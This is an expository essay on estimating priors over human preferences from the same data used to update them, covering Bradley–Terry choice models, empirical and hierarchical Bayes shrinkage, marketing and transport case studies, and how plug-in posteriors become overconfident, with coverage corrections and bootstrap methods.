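# Estimating priors over human preferences from the same data used to update on them

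## Learning what people want with a prior and an update

Value learning is the task of inferring what people want from their choices, ratings or other behaviour, so that a system can act on it. Developers of language models do this when they collect human judgments of a model's answers and train the model toward the answers people prefer. Many value-learning methods are Bayesian. The system starts with a probability for each preference a person might have and revises those probabilities as it observes the person's choices. Designers often estimate the starting probabilities from the same choices the system then uses to revise them. Statisticians call this practice empirical Bayes and have studied it since the 1950s. It tends to make estimates more accurate, because one person's choices are some evidence about what other people want, but it can also make them more confident than the evidence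 justifies.

Designers could instead try to write the preferences down. *What is ambitious value learning?* argues against this because even small errors in a written objective can lead to bad results, while machine learning is good at finding the right hypothesis in a vast space when it has data. Learning is also difficult because, as Steinhardt and Evans stress in an essay on inferring reward functions (numerical scores for outcomes) from behaviour, the data contain people's actions but not their values. Every conclusion about values therefore rests on an assumption about how values lead to actions.

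### Bayes' rule and a model of choice

Write θ for a person's true preference and D for the data on that person. Bayes' rule is then

P(θ | D) = P(D | θ) × P(θ) / P(D).

P(θ) is the prior, the probability of each possible preference before considering the person's data. P(D | θ) is the likelihood, the probability that someone with preference θ would have produced these data. It comes from a choice model, which is an assumption about how preferences lead to behaviour. P(θ | D) is the posterior, the probability of each preference after considering the data. Dividing by P(D) only rescales the posterior probabilities so that they sum to one.

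In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), θ is an entire reward function, and the rule has the same form. Using a different model of how people act changes only the likelihood, but errors in that model cause errors in the conclusions about what people want.

When the data are comparisons between two options, the standard choice model is the Bradley–Terry model. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952, according to the survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. Each option has a reward r, and the chance that a person chooses option a over option b is the logistic function of the difference:

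P(a over b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

When two options have equal rewards, the person has a 50 per cent chance of choosing either. If one option's reward is higher by 1, the chance of choosing it is 73 per cent, and if it is higher by 3, the chance is 95 per cent. People therefore usually choose the option they value more, but choose the other one more often when the rewards are close. One way to derive the formula is to assume that a random disturbance is added to each option's reward on every occasion, and that the person chooses the option with the larger total. If the disturbances are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a skewed bell curve, the result is exactly the logistic formula.

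The formula depends only on the difference between rewards. Adding 10 to every reward changes no prediction, so no number of comparisons can determine the absolute level of anyone's rewards. The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that a person's preferences follow a single order, so it cannot represent someone who tends to choose a over b, b over c and c over a. For ten options, it derives all 45 pairwise probabilities from nine free numbers.

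Developers accept these limits because the model is simple and easy to extend. A reward model is trained on human judgments to score a system's outputs. In it, r is a function of the prompt and the response, so it can score responses that nobody has compared. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the formula as a local approximation to a complex feedback process and does not imply that human values are literally single numbers or follow a logistic curve.

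### One person, three choices

Suppose an assistant offers a user, Mara, a short answer and a long answer to the same question, and she chooses one. Let θ be the reward of the short answer minus the reward of the long one. For simplicity, assume θ is either −1 (she prefers long answers), 0 (she is indifferent) or +1 (she prefers short ones). The designer guesses that half of all users are indifferent, a quarter prefer long answers and a quarter prefer short ones. Mara then picks the short answer three times in a row.

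| θ | Prior | Chance of three short choices | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.25 | 0.27³ = 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50³ = 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.38 |
| +1 | 0.25 | 0.73³ = 0.391 | 0.098 | 0.59 |

The fourth column sums to about 0.165, which is P(D), and dividing each entry by this sum gives the posterior. The system now assigns a 59 per cent probability to a preference for short answers. To predict her next choice, it averages the three logistic probabilities, weighted by the posterior, and gets a 63 per cent chance that she chooses the short answer, compared with 100 per cent if it had used only her raw record of three out of three.

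A second designer thinks strong tastes about length are rare and starts with prior probabilities of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. After the same three choices, the probability that Mara prefers short answers is only 15 per cent. The two systems would plausibly treat her differently, even though nothing about her has changed.

The disagreement fades with more data. If Mara makes sixty choices and picks the short answer in 44 of them, the first system puts more than 99 per cent on θ = +1 and the second puts 98 per cent. This is because every choice changes the odds, while the prior contributes only once. Each short choice multiplies the odds of +1 against 0 by 0.73/0.50, or about 1.46, and each long choice multiplies them by about 0.54. The prior odds are 1 to 2 for the first system and 1 to 18 for the second, a ninefold difference that equals the effect of about six short choices in a row.

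Value learning often has to work at the early end of this scale. Steinhardt and Evans expect far more data to come from short snapshots of many people than from long records of any one person. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, had 26,876 comparisons from 1,391 participants to train a reward model on, taken from PRISM, a public collection of people's judgments on language-model answers. That is about nineteen comparisons each, spread over whatever subjects the participants happened to raise. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, write that a prior avoids "the trap of letting a few data points steer us away" from the truth. A prior can keep us from reading too much into Mara's three choices, provided it is reasonable for people like her.

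### Where the prior comes from

A designer can choose the prior by judgment. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists the usual candidates for reward functions from earlier work, including a uniform prior, a Gaussian bell curve and a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1). Principles can sometimes narrow the choice. In *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons*, Whelan (2017) argued that a system for rating sports teams would be unfair if its prior favoured one team. He looked for priors that treat all teams alike, treat winning and losing symmetrically, form proper probability distributions and stay consistent when a team drops out. A Gaussian and a form of the logistic distribution both met all four conditions, though each still had one number to set.

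The numbers that fix the prior are called hyperparameters. For a Gaussian prior over θ, they are the mean and spread of the preference across the population. For a beta prior over the chance that Mara picks the short answer, they are two numbers, α and β, and after three short choices out of three the estimated chance is (α + 3)/(α + β + 3). Setting both to 1 makes every chance equally likely beforehand and gives an estimate of 80 per cent. Setting both to ½, another standard choice, gives 87.5 per cent, and setting both to 10 gives 57 per cent. Setting both to 0 is supposed to express total ignorance, but it yields no valid posterior when every choice has been the same. It's hard to see how a designer would pick among these by reasoning alone.

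A developer can avoid using the same data twice by estimating the prior from other people's choices. For example, the developer could ask five hundred volunteers to compare short and long answers, estimate the hyperparameters from their choices, and use the resulting prior for Mara. Her own choices weren't used to estimate that prior, so they count as new evidence. The developer has to pay for the extra data and hope that the volunteers resemble the eventual users.

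It is easier to use the data already in hand. The system uses the choices of all its users, including Mara, to estimate how preferences vary, then uses each user's choices again to update its estimate of that user's preferences. Raj's method does this with raters. It estimates how much they differ and pulls each rater's individual fit toward the average, which helps because separate fits are erratic for people who gave few ratings. Researchers do not always disclose this practice. The introduction to *Posterior concentration rates for empirical Bayes procedures* (2014) mentions work that sets hyperparameters from the data without explicitly saying so.

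### Two ways to use an estimated population

A system can learn its prior from its users in two ways. Empirical Bayes estimates the hyperparameters from the data and then treats the estimates as known. Hierarchical Bayes gives the hyperparameters their own prior and averages over the uncertainty that remains after seeing the data. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) uses the hierarchical approach to infer the separate goals of several demonstrators from their actions.

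Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes*, write the two side by side. With η for the hyperparameters, θᵢ for the preference of person i and Dᵢ for that person's data, the hierarchical posterior is

P(θᵢ | all data) = ∫ P(θᵢ | Dᵢ, η) P(η | all data) dη,

an average over every plausible η, weighted by how plausible it is. Empirical Bayes replaces the average with a single term, P(θᵢ | Dᵢ, η̂), where η̂ is the estimate. This is the plug-in posterior.

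In Mara's example, suppose the choices of all users imply a 70 per cent probability that the first designer's prior describes the population and a 30 per cent probability that the second's does. Empirical Bayes uses only the likelier prior and gives a 59 per cent chance that Mara prefers short answers. Hierarchical Bayes weights both priors by their probabilities and gives 0.7 × 59 + 0.3 × 15, or about 46 per cent. If data from thousands of users had raised the 70 per cent to 99, the two estimates would be nearly the same.

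In *Asymptotic behaviour of the empirical Bayes posteriors associated to maximum marginal likelihood*, Rousseau and Szabo (2015) prove that, under general conditions, the two kinds of posterior converge on the truth at the same rate as each other as data accumulate. Their uncertainty can still differ at any particular sample size.

Both methods need a justification for using one person's choices to draw conclusions about another, and the usual one is exchangeability. People are exchangeable when nothing known in advance distinguishes them, so that one prior can serve for all. Formally, shuffling their labels leaves the joint probability of their preferences unchanged. Twenty users are exchangeable if the designer knows only their account numbers. If the designer also knows that five of them listen to answers through a screen reader, and has reason to think this affects how long an answer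 they want, the twenty are no longer exchangeable, and a single prior ignores this information.

### How sure is too sure

Calibration is the standard for judging whether a system is overconfident. A system is calibrated if the things it predicts turn out true about as often as its stated probabilities imply. If the assistant gives a 63 per cent chance that a user will pick the short answer, and does this a thousand times, users should pick the short answer about 630 times. If they pick it only 550 times, the system is overconfident in those predictions.

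Coverage applies the same idea to ranges. Suppose a system gives, for each user, an interval that it thinks contains θ with 95 per cent probability. Coverage is how often such intervals contain the true value. If 950 of 1,000 users' intervals do, average coverage is 95 per cent, which matches the stated probability. But if the other fifty users are the only ones with unusual tastes, coverage for that group is zero, even though the average is still 95 per cent. It therefore matters whether a method guarantees coverage on average or for each individual.

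Coverage is also harder to check than predictive accuracy in value learning. A developer can compare predicted choices with choices the system has not yet seen, but can't check whether the intervals contain users' true preferences, because nobody knows what those are. Researchers mostly measure coverage in simulations, where they set the true values themselves.

If the prior matches the population and the choice model is right, Bayes' rule gives calibrated answers on average over that population. A prior fitted to the users' own choices only approximates the population, and each user's choices help shape the prior that the system then applies to that user. When does a system that fits its own prior become overconfident, and what can its designers do about it?

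## Estimating the prior from many people, and what shrinkage gains

A designer can estimate how much people's preferences vary without observing those preferences directly. Observed scores differ between people because people want different things and because each score contains noise. If the designer knows how much variation the noise alone would produce, any variation beyond that must come from real differences between people.

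### The normal model

Morris (1983), in *Parametric Empirical Bayes Inference*, works this out for bell curves. Suppose a system has k users and condenses each user's choices into one score, Yᵢ. The score might be the reward difference between short and long answers that best fits the choices of user i, and θᵢ is the true difference. The score is right on average but has a sampling variance V, so

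Yᵢ given θᵢ ~ N(θᵢ, V),

where N(m, v) stands for a normal distribution, or Gaussian bell curve, with mean m and variance v. V falls as a user makes more choices. Designers usually have to estimate it, for instance from the inconsistency of each person's own choices, but the derivation treats it as known and equal for everyone. The preferences also follow a bell curve across the population:

θᵢ ~ N(μ, A).

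Each score is a preference plus independent noise, and the variances of independent quantities add. Therefore

Yᵢ ~ N(μ, V + A).

The individual preferences no longer appear in the formula, which describes only the scores. The average of the scores estimates μ and their variance estimates V + A, so subtracting V gives an estimate of A. If V is 1 and the scores of thousands of users have a variance of 5, A is about 4, and most of the variation comes from real differences between users' preferences. If the variance is 1.1, A is about 0.1, and nearly all of the variation is noise.

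Given μ and A, Bayes' rule multiplies two bell curves for each user, the prior centred on μ and the likelihood centred on Yᵢ. The product is another bell curve. Its precision, which is one divided by its variance, is the sum of the two precisions, 1/V + 1/A. Its mean is the average of Yᵢ and μ weighted by those precisions:

(Yᵢ/V + μ/A) / (1/V + 1/A) = (A Yᵢ + V μ) / (V + A).

Writing B for V/(V + A) gives

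posterior mean = (1 − B)Yᵢ + Bμ, posterior variance = V(1 − B).

B is the shrinkage factor, the share of the observed scatter that is noise. Each person's estimate equals their own score when B is 0 and the population mean when B is 1.

To estimate B, the designer adds up the squared deviations of the scores from their mean and calls the total S. Under the model, S is V + A times a chi-squared variable with k − 1 degrees of freedom, and the reciprocal of such a variable averages 1/(k − 3). It follows that

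B̂ = (k − 3)V/S

equals B on average. The formula needs at least four people. A designer might have expected k − 1 in place of k − 3, since S/(k − 1) is the usual estimate of V + A. But B is a curved function of A, and guessing A too low raises B by more than guessing it equally too high lowers it. Using k − 1 would therefore shrink people too much on average.

### Ten users

Suppose ten users with V = 1 have scores that lie 2, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, −1, −1, −1 and −2 units from their mean. The squares add up to S = 14, so B̂ = 7 × 1/14 = 0.5. The system treats half of the scatter as noise and moves everyone halfway to the mean. It estimates that the user who scored 2 units above the mean has a true preference only 1 unit above it. With k − 1 in the formula instead of k − 3, B̂ would have been 0.64 and the estimate 0.71 units above the mean.

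The estimate for this user depends on the other nine users. If the others had differed more and S had been 28, B̂ would have been 0.25 and the system would have put this user at 1.5, even though the user's own choices were the same. An S below 7 makes B̂ larger than 1, which would move estimates past the mean. Morris prevents this by keeping the estimate of A at or above zero, which limits B̂ to at most 7/9 for ten users.

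In practice V usually differs between people, because some make three choices and others sixty. Each person therefore has their own factor, Vᵢ/(Vᵢ + A). Ignoring the small-sample correction, if A is 1, a score with a variance of 4 moves 80 per cent of the way to the mean, while one with a variance of 0.2 moves 17 per cent. No single formula gives A when the variances differ, so Morris starts from a guess, uses it to weight the users, recalculates A and repeats, which usually takes four to eight rounds.

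### How much the error falls

The gain is easy to calculate when everyone has the same V. Using the raw scores gives an average squared error of V per person. A designer who knew μ and A exactly would reduce it to V(1 − B). For a designer who has to estimate both from k people, Morris's formula gives

V(1 − B) + 3VB/k.

One third of the second term is error from estimating μ, and the rest is error from estimating B. If the true B is 0.5 and V is 1, the raw scores have an error of 1. A known prior would reduce it to 0.5, a prior estimated from ten users reduces it to 0.65, and one estimated from a hundred users reduces it to 0.515. A fairly small group is therefore enough to get most of the accuracy that pooling can add, though it is harder to determine how sure the system should be of its estimates.

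These figures are averages over users drawn from the assumed population. In 1961, Willard James and Charles Stein proved a stronger result that assumes no population. For any fixed set of true values, shrinking the scores gives a lower expected total squared error, averaged over the noise alone, than leaving them unchanged. *Empirical Bayes methods in classical and Bayesian inference* (Petrone, Rizzelli and colleagues, 2014) derives the James–Stein estimator as an empirical Bayes estimate with a centre chosen in advance. The result requires at least three people with such a centre, and at least four when the scores are shrunk toward their own average.

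The theorem holds even for unrelated quantities, although the gain is then likely to be tiny. Values that are far apart make S large and B̂ small, so the estimator hardly moves them.

James and Stein's result covers the total error across people, however, and one person's error may rise. Suppose B is 0.5 and V is 1, and ignore the error in estimating them. For a user whose true preference lies d units from the mean, shrinkage gives an expected squared error of 0.25 + 0.25d². That is 0.25 for someone at the mean and 2.5 for someone 3 units away, compared with 1 for either without shrinkage. Shrinkage raises the expected error for anyone more than about 1.7 units from the mean, which is about one user in twelve in a normal population with A = 1.

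The theorem also assumes that everyone's errors matter equally. Morris points out that it fails if errors about one person matter even twice as much as errors about the others. A developer who has reason to worry more about mistakes with certain users can't rely on it.

### Eighteen baseball players

The best-known demonstration uses batting averages, whose true values eventually became known. Morris took 18 baseball players after their first 45 at-bats and predicted each player's average for the season. The early averages had a mean of .266 and a maximum of .400. The estimated B was 0.675, so about two thirds of the apparent difference between players was luck. For the player batting .400, shrinkage predicts a season average of about .310.

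Morris also gave each player a 95 per cent interval. The classical intervals, which use only a player's own record, covered 17 of the 18 season averages. The empirical Bayes intervals covered all 18 and were 37 per cent shorter. The classical method missed Thurman Munson, who started badly but finished on .318. His classical interval ran from .046 to .304, and his empirical Bayes interval ran from .152 to .320.

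Eighteen players are too few to distinguish 95 per cent coverage from 90 per cent, so the result is better evidence that the estimates are accurate than that the intervals are calibrated. Morris also widened the intervals to allow for error in the estimated prior, which the plain plug-in posterior does not do.

Morris lists other successes, including estimates of false-alarm rates at New York fire-alarm boxes and of incomes in American districts with fewer than 500 people. In each case shrinkage predicted new data better than the traditional method. He chose the list for its successes, so we can't infer from it how often the method fails. He expected it to fail when the group is badly chosen, and thought that adding a pitcher to the 18 batters would probably make everyone's estimates worse.

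Schultzberg and Frånberg's *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) reports a similar result for online experiments in which a company shows two versions of a product to different users. In simulations comparing methods of analysis, a well-calibrated prior estimated from past tests gave the lowest estimation error. But if a company keeps only its winning tests, or pools tests from dissimilar programmes, the prior can be wrong however many tests it includes.

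### Robbins and a prior of any shape

The normal model assumes that preferences follow a bell curve. Herbert Robbins, who introduced the term "empirical Bayes" in the 1950s, mostly did without any such assumption. (Corrado Gini had used an idea similar to empirical Bayes for proportions in 1911.) Robbins's method is easiest to follow with counts.

Suppose an assistant has a button that shortens an answer, and each user presses it at their own average rate of θ times a month. If the presses are independent, the number x in a given month follows a Poisson distribution, with probability e^(−θ)θˣ/x!. Let f(x) be the share of all users who press x times, which is this probability averaged over the unknown population of rates. To find the average rate among users who pressed x times, multiply the probability by θ before averaging, then divide by f(x). But

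θ × e^(−θ)θˣ/x! = (x + 1) × e^(−θ)θ^(x+1)/(x + 1)!,

and the average of the right-hand side is (x + 1) f(x + 1). The posterior mean is therefore

(x + 1) f(x + 1) / f(x).

The prior no longer appears, so the designer only has to count users. If 120 users pressed the button three times and 60 pressed it four times, the estimated rate for those who pressed three times is 4 × 60/120 = 2. Petrone and colleagues explain that this estimate approaches the right answer as the number of users grows, whatever the distribution of rates.

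The formula can be very erratic before then. If four users pressed nine times and nobody pressed ten times, it gives those four an estimated rate of zero. Morris recommends assuming a shape for the prior when the group is of moderate size, and doubts that many problems have enough cases with a common prior to do without one.

When μ and A are known, assuming the wrong shape for the population does not change the average squared error of the point estimates. Morris cites a theorem which implies that the rule (1 − B)Y + Bμ has an average squared error of V(1 − B) for every population with that mean and variance. Suppose half the users have θ = +1 and half have θ = −1. The rule pulls estimates toward zero, where there are no users, but its average squared error is still V(1 − B). A method that recognised the two groups would do better. The theorem concerns only squared error and gives no similar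 guarantee for intervals.

### Conjoint analysis in marketing

Market researchers applied these ideas to human preferences early. In conjoint analysis, a researcher shows people products described by several attributes, such as price and brand, and infers from their choices or ratings how much they value each attribute. Like the designers of value-learning systems, market researchers had only a few answers from each person. Allenby and Rossi note in *Hierarchical Bayes Model* that people often tire after 15 to 20 questions. From the mid-1990s, researchers dealt with the shortage of answers by estimating the distribution of tastes across the population together with each person's own tastes.

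Allenby and Rossi describe a study for a regional bank that wanted to offer credit cards outside its home area. Interviewers telephoned 946 customers and asked each to choose between pairs of cards that differed in two attributes, such as the interest rate and the annual fee. Each customer made 13 to 17 choices, for a total of 14,799. The researchers wanted to estimate 14 numbers for each person, but each person had compared only some of the attributes, so nobody's tastes could be estimated from their own answers alone.

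The choice model was logistic, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and a card's reward was the sum of the values of its features. The 14 values were normally distributed across customers, with a mean that could vary with age, income and gender. The researchers fitted this model by hierarchical Bayes. A computer drew plausible values for each customer, given that customer's choices and the current guess about the population distribution. It then drew a plausible population distribution given everyone's values, and repeated both steps 20,000 times.

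On average, customers valued a card from an out-of-state bank 3.758 units lower than an otherwise identical one. A customer with that average taste would choose the out-of-state card only about 2 per cent of the time. But the standard deviation across customers was about 4 units, which implies that roughly one in six didn't mind an out-of-state bank or preferred one.

Because tastes varied, relying on the average taste would have led the bank to the wrong card for its keenest customers. On average, a low interest rate made up for the out-of-state penalty slightly better than a low annual fee did. But the customers who cared most about fees also tended to mind the bank's location least. The researchers estimated that 7.5 per cent of the distribution lay above a high threshold of enthusiasm for the low-fee card, against 4.5 per cent for the low-interest card. Individual tastes remained quite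 uncertain, and Allenby and Rossi warn that using a single best estimate for each person makes predictions overconfident.

Another marketing paper, *Hierarchical Bayes Conjoint Analysis*, deleted answers at random from a full questionnaire and found that the method could still estimate individual tastes when too few answers remained to fit each person separately. It also found that, on a fixed budget, asking more people fewer questions each is better when tastes vary a lot relative to the noise in the answers. A simulation study, *Hierarchical Bayes versus Finite Mixture Conjoint Analysis Models*, found that hierarchical Bayes did well even when the simulated tastes came from a mixture of distributions, which fits with Morris's point about shape.

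### Mixed logit in transport

Transport economists use a closely related model called mixed logit, which averages the logistic formula for one person's choice over a distribution of tastes. The researcher finds the distribution that makes everyone's observed choices most probable, and can then use it as the prior when applying Bayes' rule to each person. Kenneth Train traces the first applications to models of car demand in 1980, although the method became fully practical only when computers could do the averaging by simulation.

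Models that let tastes vary between people are often used to put a price on travel time. In *Mixed Logit Estimation of the Value of Travel Time*, Algers, Bergström and colleagues (1998) estimated a median value of 57 Swedish kronor an hour for long-distance car trips using such a model. When they assumed that everyone had the same tastes, their estimate was 89 kronor.

Hensher and Greene (2001), in *The Mixed Logit Model*, found an even larger dependence on the assumed population. In their data, 274 New Zealand drivers each made 16 choices between roads that differed in travel time, tolls and other features. The average value of an hour saved was $5.76 if only the taste for saving time varied between drivers, $4.77 if only the taste for saving money varied, and $23.46 if both did. The model in which both varied fitted the choices best. Its average was high largely because Hensher and Greene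 had assumed a distribution with a long upper tail, which produced a few extreme values. Dropping the top 2 per cent of values cut the average to $9.09. A value of time is a ratio of two tastes, so the reassuring results about shape do not apply to it.

Revelt and Train (1999), in *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit*, tested whether the estimated population helps to predict an individual, using households choosing an electricity supplier. They first simulated customers whose tastes they knew, with the true population as the prior. Even with this perfect prior, a handful of choices left a lot unknown about a customer. The estimate of a taste was off by an average of 0.8 population standard deviations with no choices, about 0.72 with one, 0.45 with ten and 0.25 with fifty.

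Revelt and Train then studied 361 real customers, each of whom had made 8 to 12 choices among four suppliers. They set aside each customer's last choice, estimated the distribution of preferences in the population from the rest, and updated it with each customer's earlier choices. The update raised the average probability they gave to the customer's actual last choice from 0.35 to 0.50. The prediction improved for 260 customers and got worse for 101. Hensher and Greene report a bigger rise, from 0.61 to 0.86, for 210 travellers in another dataset, but they scored each traveller on the same choice they had used for the update, so their result is weak evidence of how well the method predicts new choices.

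In Revelt and Train's test, treating the estimated population as exact gave the chosen supplier an average probability of 0.52, slightly higher than the 0.50 they got by allowing for error in the estimate. This difference may not favour the plug-in posterior, because overconfident forecasts can score higher on this measure than accurate ones. If a customer picks one of two suppliers 70 per cent of the time, a forecast of 70 per cent gives the chosen supplier an average probability of 0.58, while a forecast of 100 per cent gives it 0.70. Confidence alone could easily explain the rise from 0.50 to 0.52, though it would be surprising if it explained the rise from 0.35 to 0.50.

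## Why an estimated prior makes the answer too certain

The plug-in posterior treats the estimated population as exact. Estimates of a preference's mean and spread from ten users, or even a few hundred, both contain some error, which carries over into every user's estimate. The plug-in formula leaves this error out of the stated uncertainty.

A standard identity in probability shows what is missing. With η for the hyperparameters,

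Var(θᵢ | data) = E[Var(θᵢ | data, η) | data] + Var(E[θᵢ | data, η] | data).

The first term is the uncertainty about person i that would remain if the designer knew η, averaged over the plausible values of η. The second term measures how much the estimate for person i varies across those values. Hierarchical Bayes includes both terms. The plug-in posterior uses only one value of η, so its second term is zero.

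The plug-in posterior also replaces the average in the first term with the variance at η̂, which can be too high or too low. In Mara's example from the first section, the plug-in variance is 0.31 and the hierarchical variance is 0.29, because the likelier of the two priors was also the vaguer one. An estimated prior therefore doesn't make every answer too certain. In the normal model, this replacement does little harm because V(1 − B) changes in proportion to B, so errors in B̂ roughly cancel. The plug-in posterior is then overconfident on average because it omits the second term.

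This problem is separate from counting Mara's choices twice. If a designer estimates a prior from ten volunteers, not including Mara, and applies it to her as though it were exact, the second term is still missing.

### Unknown mean, unknown spread

In the ten-user example, the scores gave B̂ = 0.5, and the system estimated that a user who scored 2 units above the mean had a true preference 1 unit above it. The plug-in variance is V(1 − B) = 0.5, which gives a 95 per cent interval of 1 ± 1.39.

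*Small Area Shrinkage Estimation* (Datta and Ghosh, 2012) divides the missing variance into a part for the unknown mean and a part for the unknown spread. The average of ten scores has a variance of (V + A)/k, or 0.2. Each user's estimate gives that average a weight of B = 0.5, so the unknown mean adds 0.5² × 0.2 = 0.05. In general, this part equals VB/k and is the same for every user.

Uncertainty about the spread affects the estimates through B. Each estimate is the user's score minus B times the score's distance from the mean, so an error of 0.1 in B doesn't change the estimate for a user at the mean but changes it by 0.2 for a user 2 units away. The added variance is the variance of B multiplied by the squared distance. Morris approximates the variance of B as 2B̂²/(k − 3), which is (2/7)(0.25) = 0.0714 here. For the user 2 units away, this adds 0.0714 × 4 = 0.286 to the variance.

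The total variance is 0.55 + 0.286 = 0.836, and the interval becomes 1 ± 1.79, about 29 per cent wider than the plug-in interval. For a user at the mean, the variance is 0.55 and the interval is 5 per cent wider. The correction is largest for users far from the mean because their estimates depend most on how much the system shrinks their estimates toward it.

A variance of 0.071 means that B̂ = 0.5 has a standard error of 0.27, which may look excessive. Some data reanalysed by van der Merwe, Groenewald and van der Merwe (1988), in *Approximated Bayes and Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals*, suggest that B really can be this hard to pin down. Ten people performed a reaction-time task under seven conditions, and the researchers repeated the whole experiment ten times. Estimates of B from the separate repetitions ran from 0.14 to 0.64, although the people were the same each time. (Some of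 this variation came from V, which also had to be estimated afresh.)

### How often the plug-in interval misses

Datta and Ghosh give approximate formulas for the coverage of plug-in intervals. For ten users with B = 0.5, nominal 95 per cent intervals contain the true preference about 89 per cent of the time. Coverage is about 91 per cent for a user at the mean and 85 per cent for one as far from the mean as the user in the example. These figures are rough because the formulas are meant for larger groups.

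The shortfall depends on the ratio of noise to real variation as well as on the number of people. With a hundred users and B = 0.5, coverage is 94.4 per cent by the same formula. If the noise variance is four times the variance of true preferences, so that B = 0.8, coverage with a hundred users is only about 89 per cent. The plug-in interval is least reliable when individual scores are noisy and people are alike, which is also when pooling helps most.

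Yoshimori and Lahiri (2014), in *A second-order efficient empirical Bayes confidence interval*, used simulation to measure coverage in small area estimation, where statisticians estimate quantities such as average income for districts with few survey responses. Districts take the place of users, and the mathematics is the same. With 15 districts, a true A of 1 and sampling variances between 0.3 and 0.7, nominal 95 per cent plug-in intervals covered the true value 90 to 92 per cent of the time. In a second setting, three of the districts had a sampling variance of 4, and coverage for those three fell to 88 per cent. At that rate, a system's intervals would miss the true value for nearly one user in eight, instead of the intended one in twenty.

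Coverage was even lower for a district with very noisy data that differed from the others in a known characteristic that helped to set its prior mean. In the worst such case, coverage was 85 per cent with the same plug-in method and 78 per cent with a version that used another estimate of A. A comparable user would have few recorded choices and an age or language that is unusual among the people who supplied the prior.

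Morris notes that coverage is dependent across people, because every interval uses the same estimated mean and spread. If the system underestimates A, its intervals are too narrow for all its users at once. A developer with one population of users can't count on good and bad estimates of A averaging out.

### When the estimated spread is zero

Suppose there are ten users, V = 1, and true preferences vary between people with A = 0.25. The scores should then have a variance of 1.25, but with only ten scores, the observed variance falls below 1 in about 38 per cent of samples. Subtracting V from the observed variance then gives a negative number, and the usual practice is to set the estimate of A to zero.

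B is then 1, so the system assigns the population mean to all ten users. The plug-in variance V(1 − B) is 0, so the system's estimates leave no uncertainty about the users' preferences, even though the users in fact differ. The intervals have no width and cover nobody. Even if the intervals covered every user in all the other samples, coverage could not exceed 62 per cent. New choices by one user won't change that user's estimate as long as the designer keeps the fitted prior, because Bayes' rule cannot revise a prior that puts all its probability on one value.

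The failure is rarer when the group is larger or people differ more. It happens in about 7 per cent of samples with a hundred users and A = 0.25, and in about 12 per cent with ten users and A = 1.

Such a sample gives little reason for certainty. Suppose S = 9, which puts the estimate of A exactly at zero. The likelihood of A = 0.25 is then 90 per cent of the likelihood of A = 0, and the likelihood of A = 1 is still 42 per cent of it. The scores hardly distinguish between a population with no differences and one with moderate differences, but the plug-in posterior uses only A = 0, the value with the highest likelihood.

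Preventing the estimate from reaching zero removes much of the problem. In Yoshimori and Lahiri's simulations, an estimate of A that is always positive raised plug-in coverage from 88–93 per cent to about 94–95 per cent in the two simpler settings. For the district with noisy data and an unusual characteristic, coverage was still only 88 per cent in the worst case. Casella and Hwang (2012), in *Shrinkage Confidence Procedures*, similarly find that for regions that cover all the true values jointly, keeping the radius away from zero is important for maintaining coverage.

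### Morris's interval

Morris proposed using the corrected variance for everyone and keeping the usual multiplier of 1.96. His limit on B̂, which is 7/9 for ten users, also prevents the collapse, so a user at the mean still gets an interval of ± 1.07 when the estimate of A is zero.

Averaged over the ten users in the example, the corrected variance is 0.65, which matches the expected squared error that the previous section gave for a prior estimated from ten people. The plug-in posterior variance is only 0.5, so the corrected interval is wider than the plug-in interval by about the right amount. It is still narrower on average than an interval based on raw scores, but anyone more than about 2.5 units from the mean would get a wider interval than their own score alone would give.

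The method's main attraction is that the calculation takes a few lines of arithmetic. Morris had mathematical and numerical evidence that coverage is never noticeably below the stated level, but no proof. When A is small, the intervals are too wide, so coverage is well above 95 per cent. Yoshimori and Lahiri cite a later proof that the coverage error shrinks in proportion to 1/k, no faster than the plug-in error.

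Another option is to keep the plug-in variance and enlarge the multiplier. In the ten-user example, a correction that Datta and Ghosh describe would replace 1.96 with about 2.49, widening the interval from ± 1.39 to ± 1.76. The correction is the same for every user, so it makes the intervals for users near the mean wider than necessary. In simulations with 30 groups, the corrected intervals were generally too wide.

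### Simulating the error with a bootstrap

Nan Laird and Thomas Louis took a different approach in *Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals Based on Bootstrap Samples* (1987). A bootstrap measures the error of an estimate by repeating the estimation on artificial data. For the ten users, the computer would

1. draw ten artificial preferences from the estimated population and add noise with variance V to get ten artificial scores;
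2. estimate the mean and spread again from the artificial scores;
3. use these new estimates as the prior for the real user, together with that user's real score;
4. repeat the process many times and average the resulting posteriors.

The new estimates vary between repetitions about as much as real estimates would vary between samples of ten people. This makes the averaged posterior wider than any single plug-in posterior, without anyone having to derive a formula for the extra variance.

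The coverage figures come from a later method based on this one, which keeps the plug-in centre and variance but uses the bootstrap to replace 1.96 with better cut-off points. In simulations by Yoshimori and Lahiri, its coverage was between 94.6 and 95.5 per cent in every setting, including those where the plug-in interval did worst. Its intervals were only modestly wider than the plug-in ones. For districts with a sampling variance of 0.7, the average length was 2.7, compared with 2.4 for the plug-in interval and 3.3 for the raw scores.

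The main drawback is the amount of computation. Yoshimori and Lahiri used 6,000 artificial samples for each dataset, which is manageable for a formula with two hyperparameters but would be prohibitive if each new estimate meant retraining a large model. Errors in the population the bootstrap starts from also carry over into its results. If the estimate of A is zero, all the artificial people are identical, and the simulation can't show what happens when people differ. Two earlier simulation studies found that the method performed poorly with a standard estimate of A that can reach zero, so the good results above use one that stays positive.

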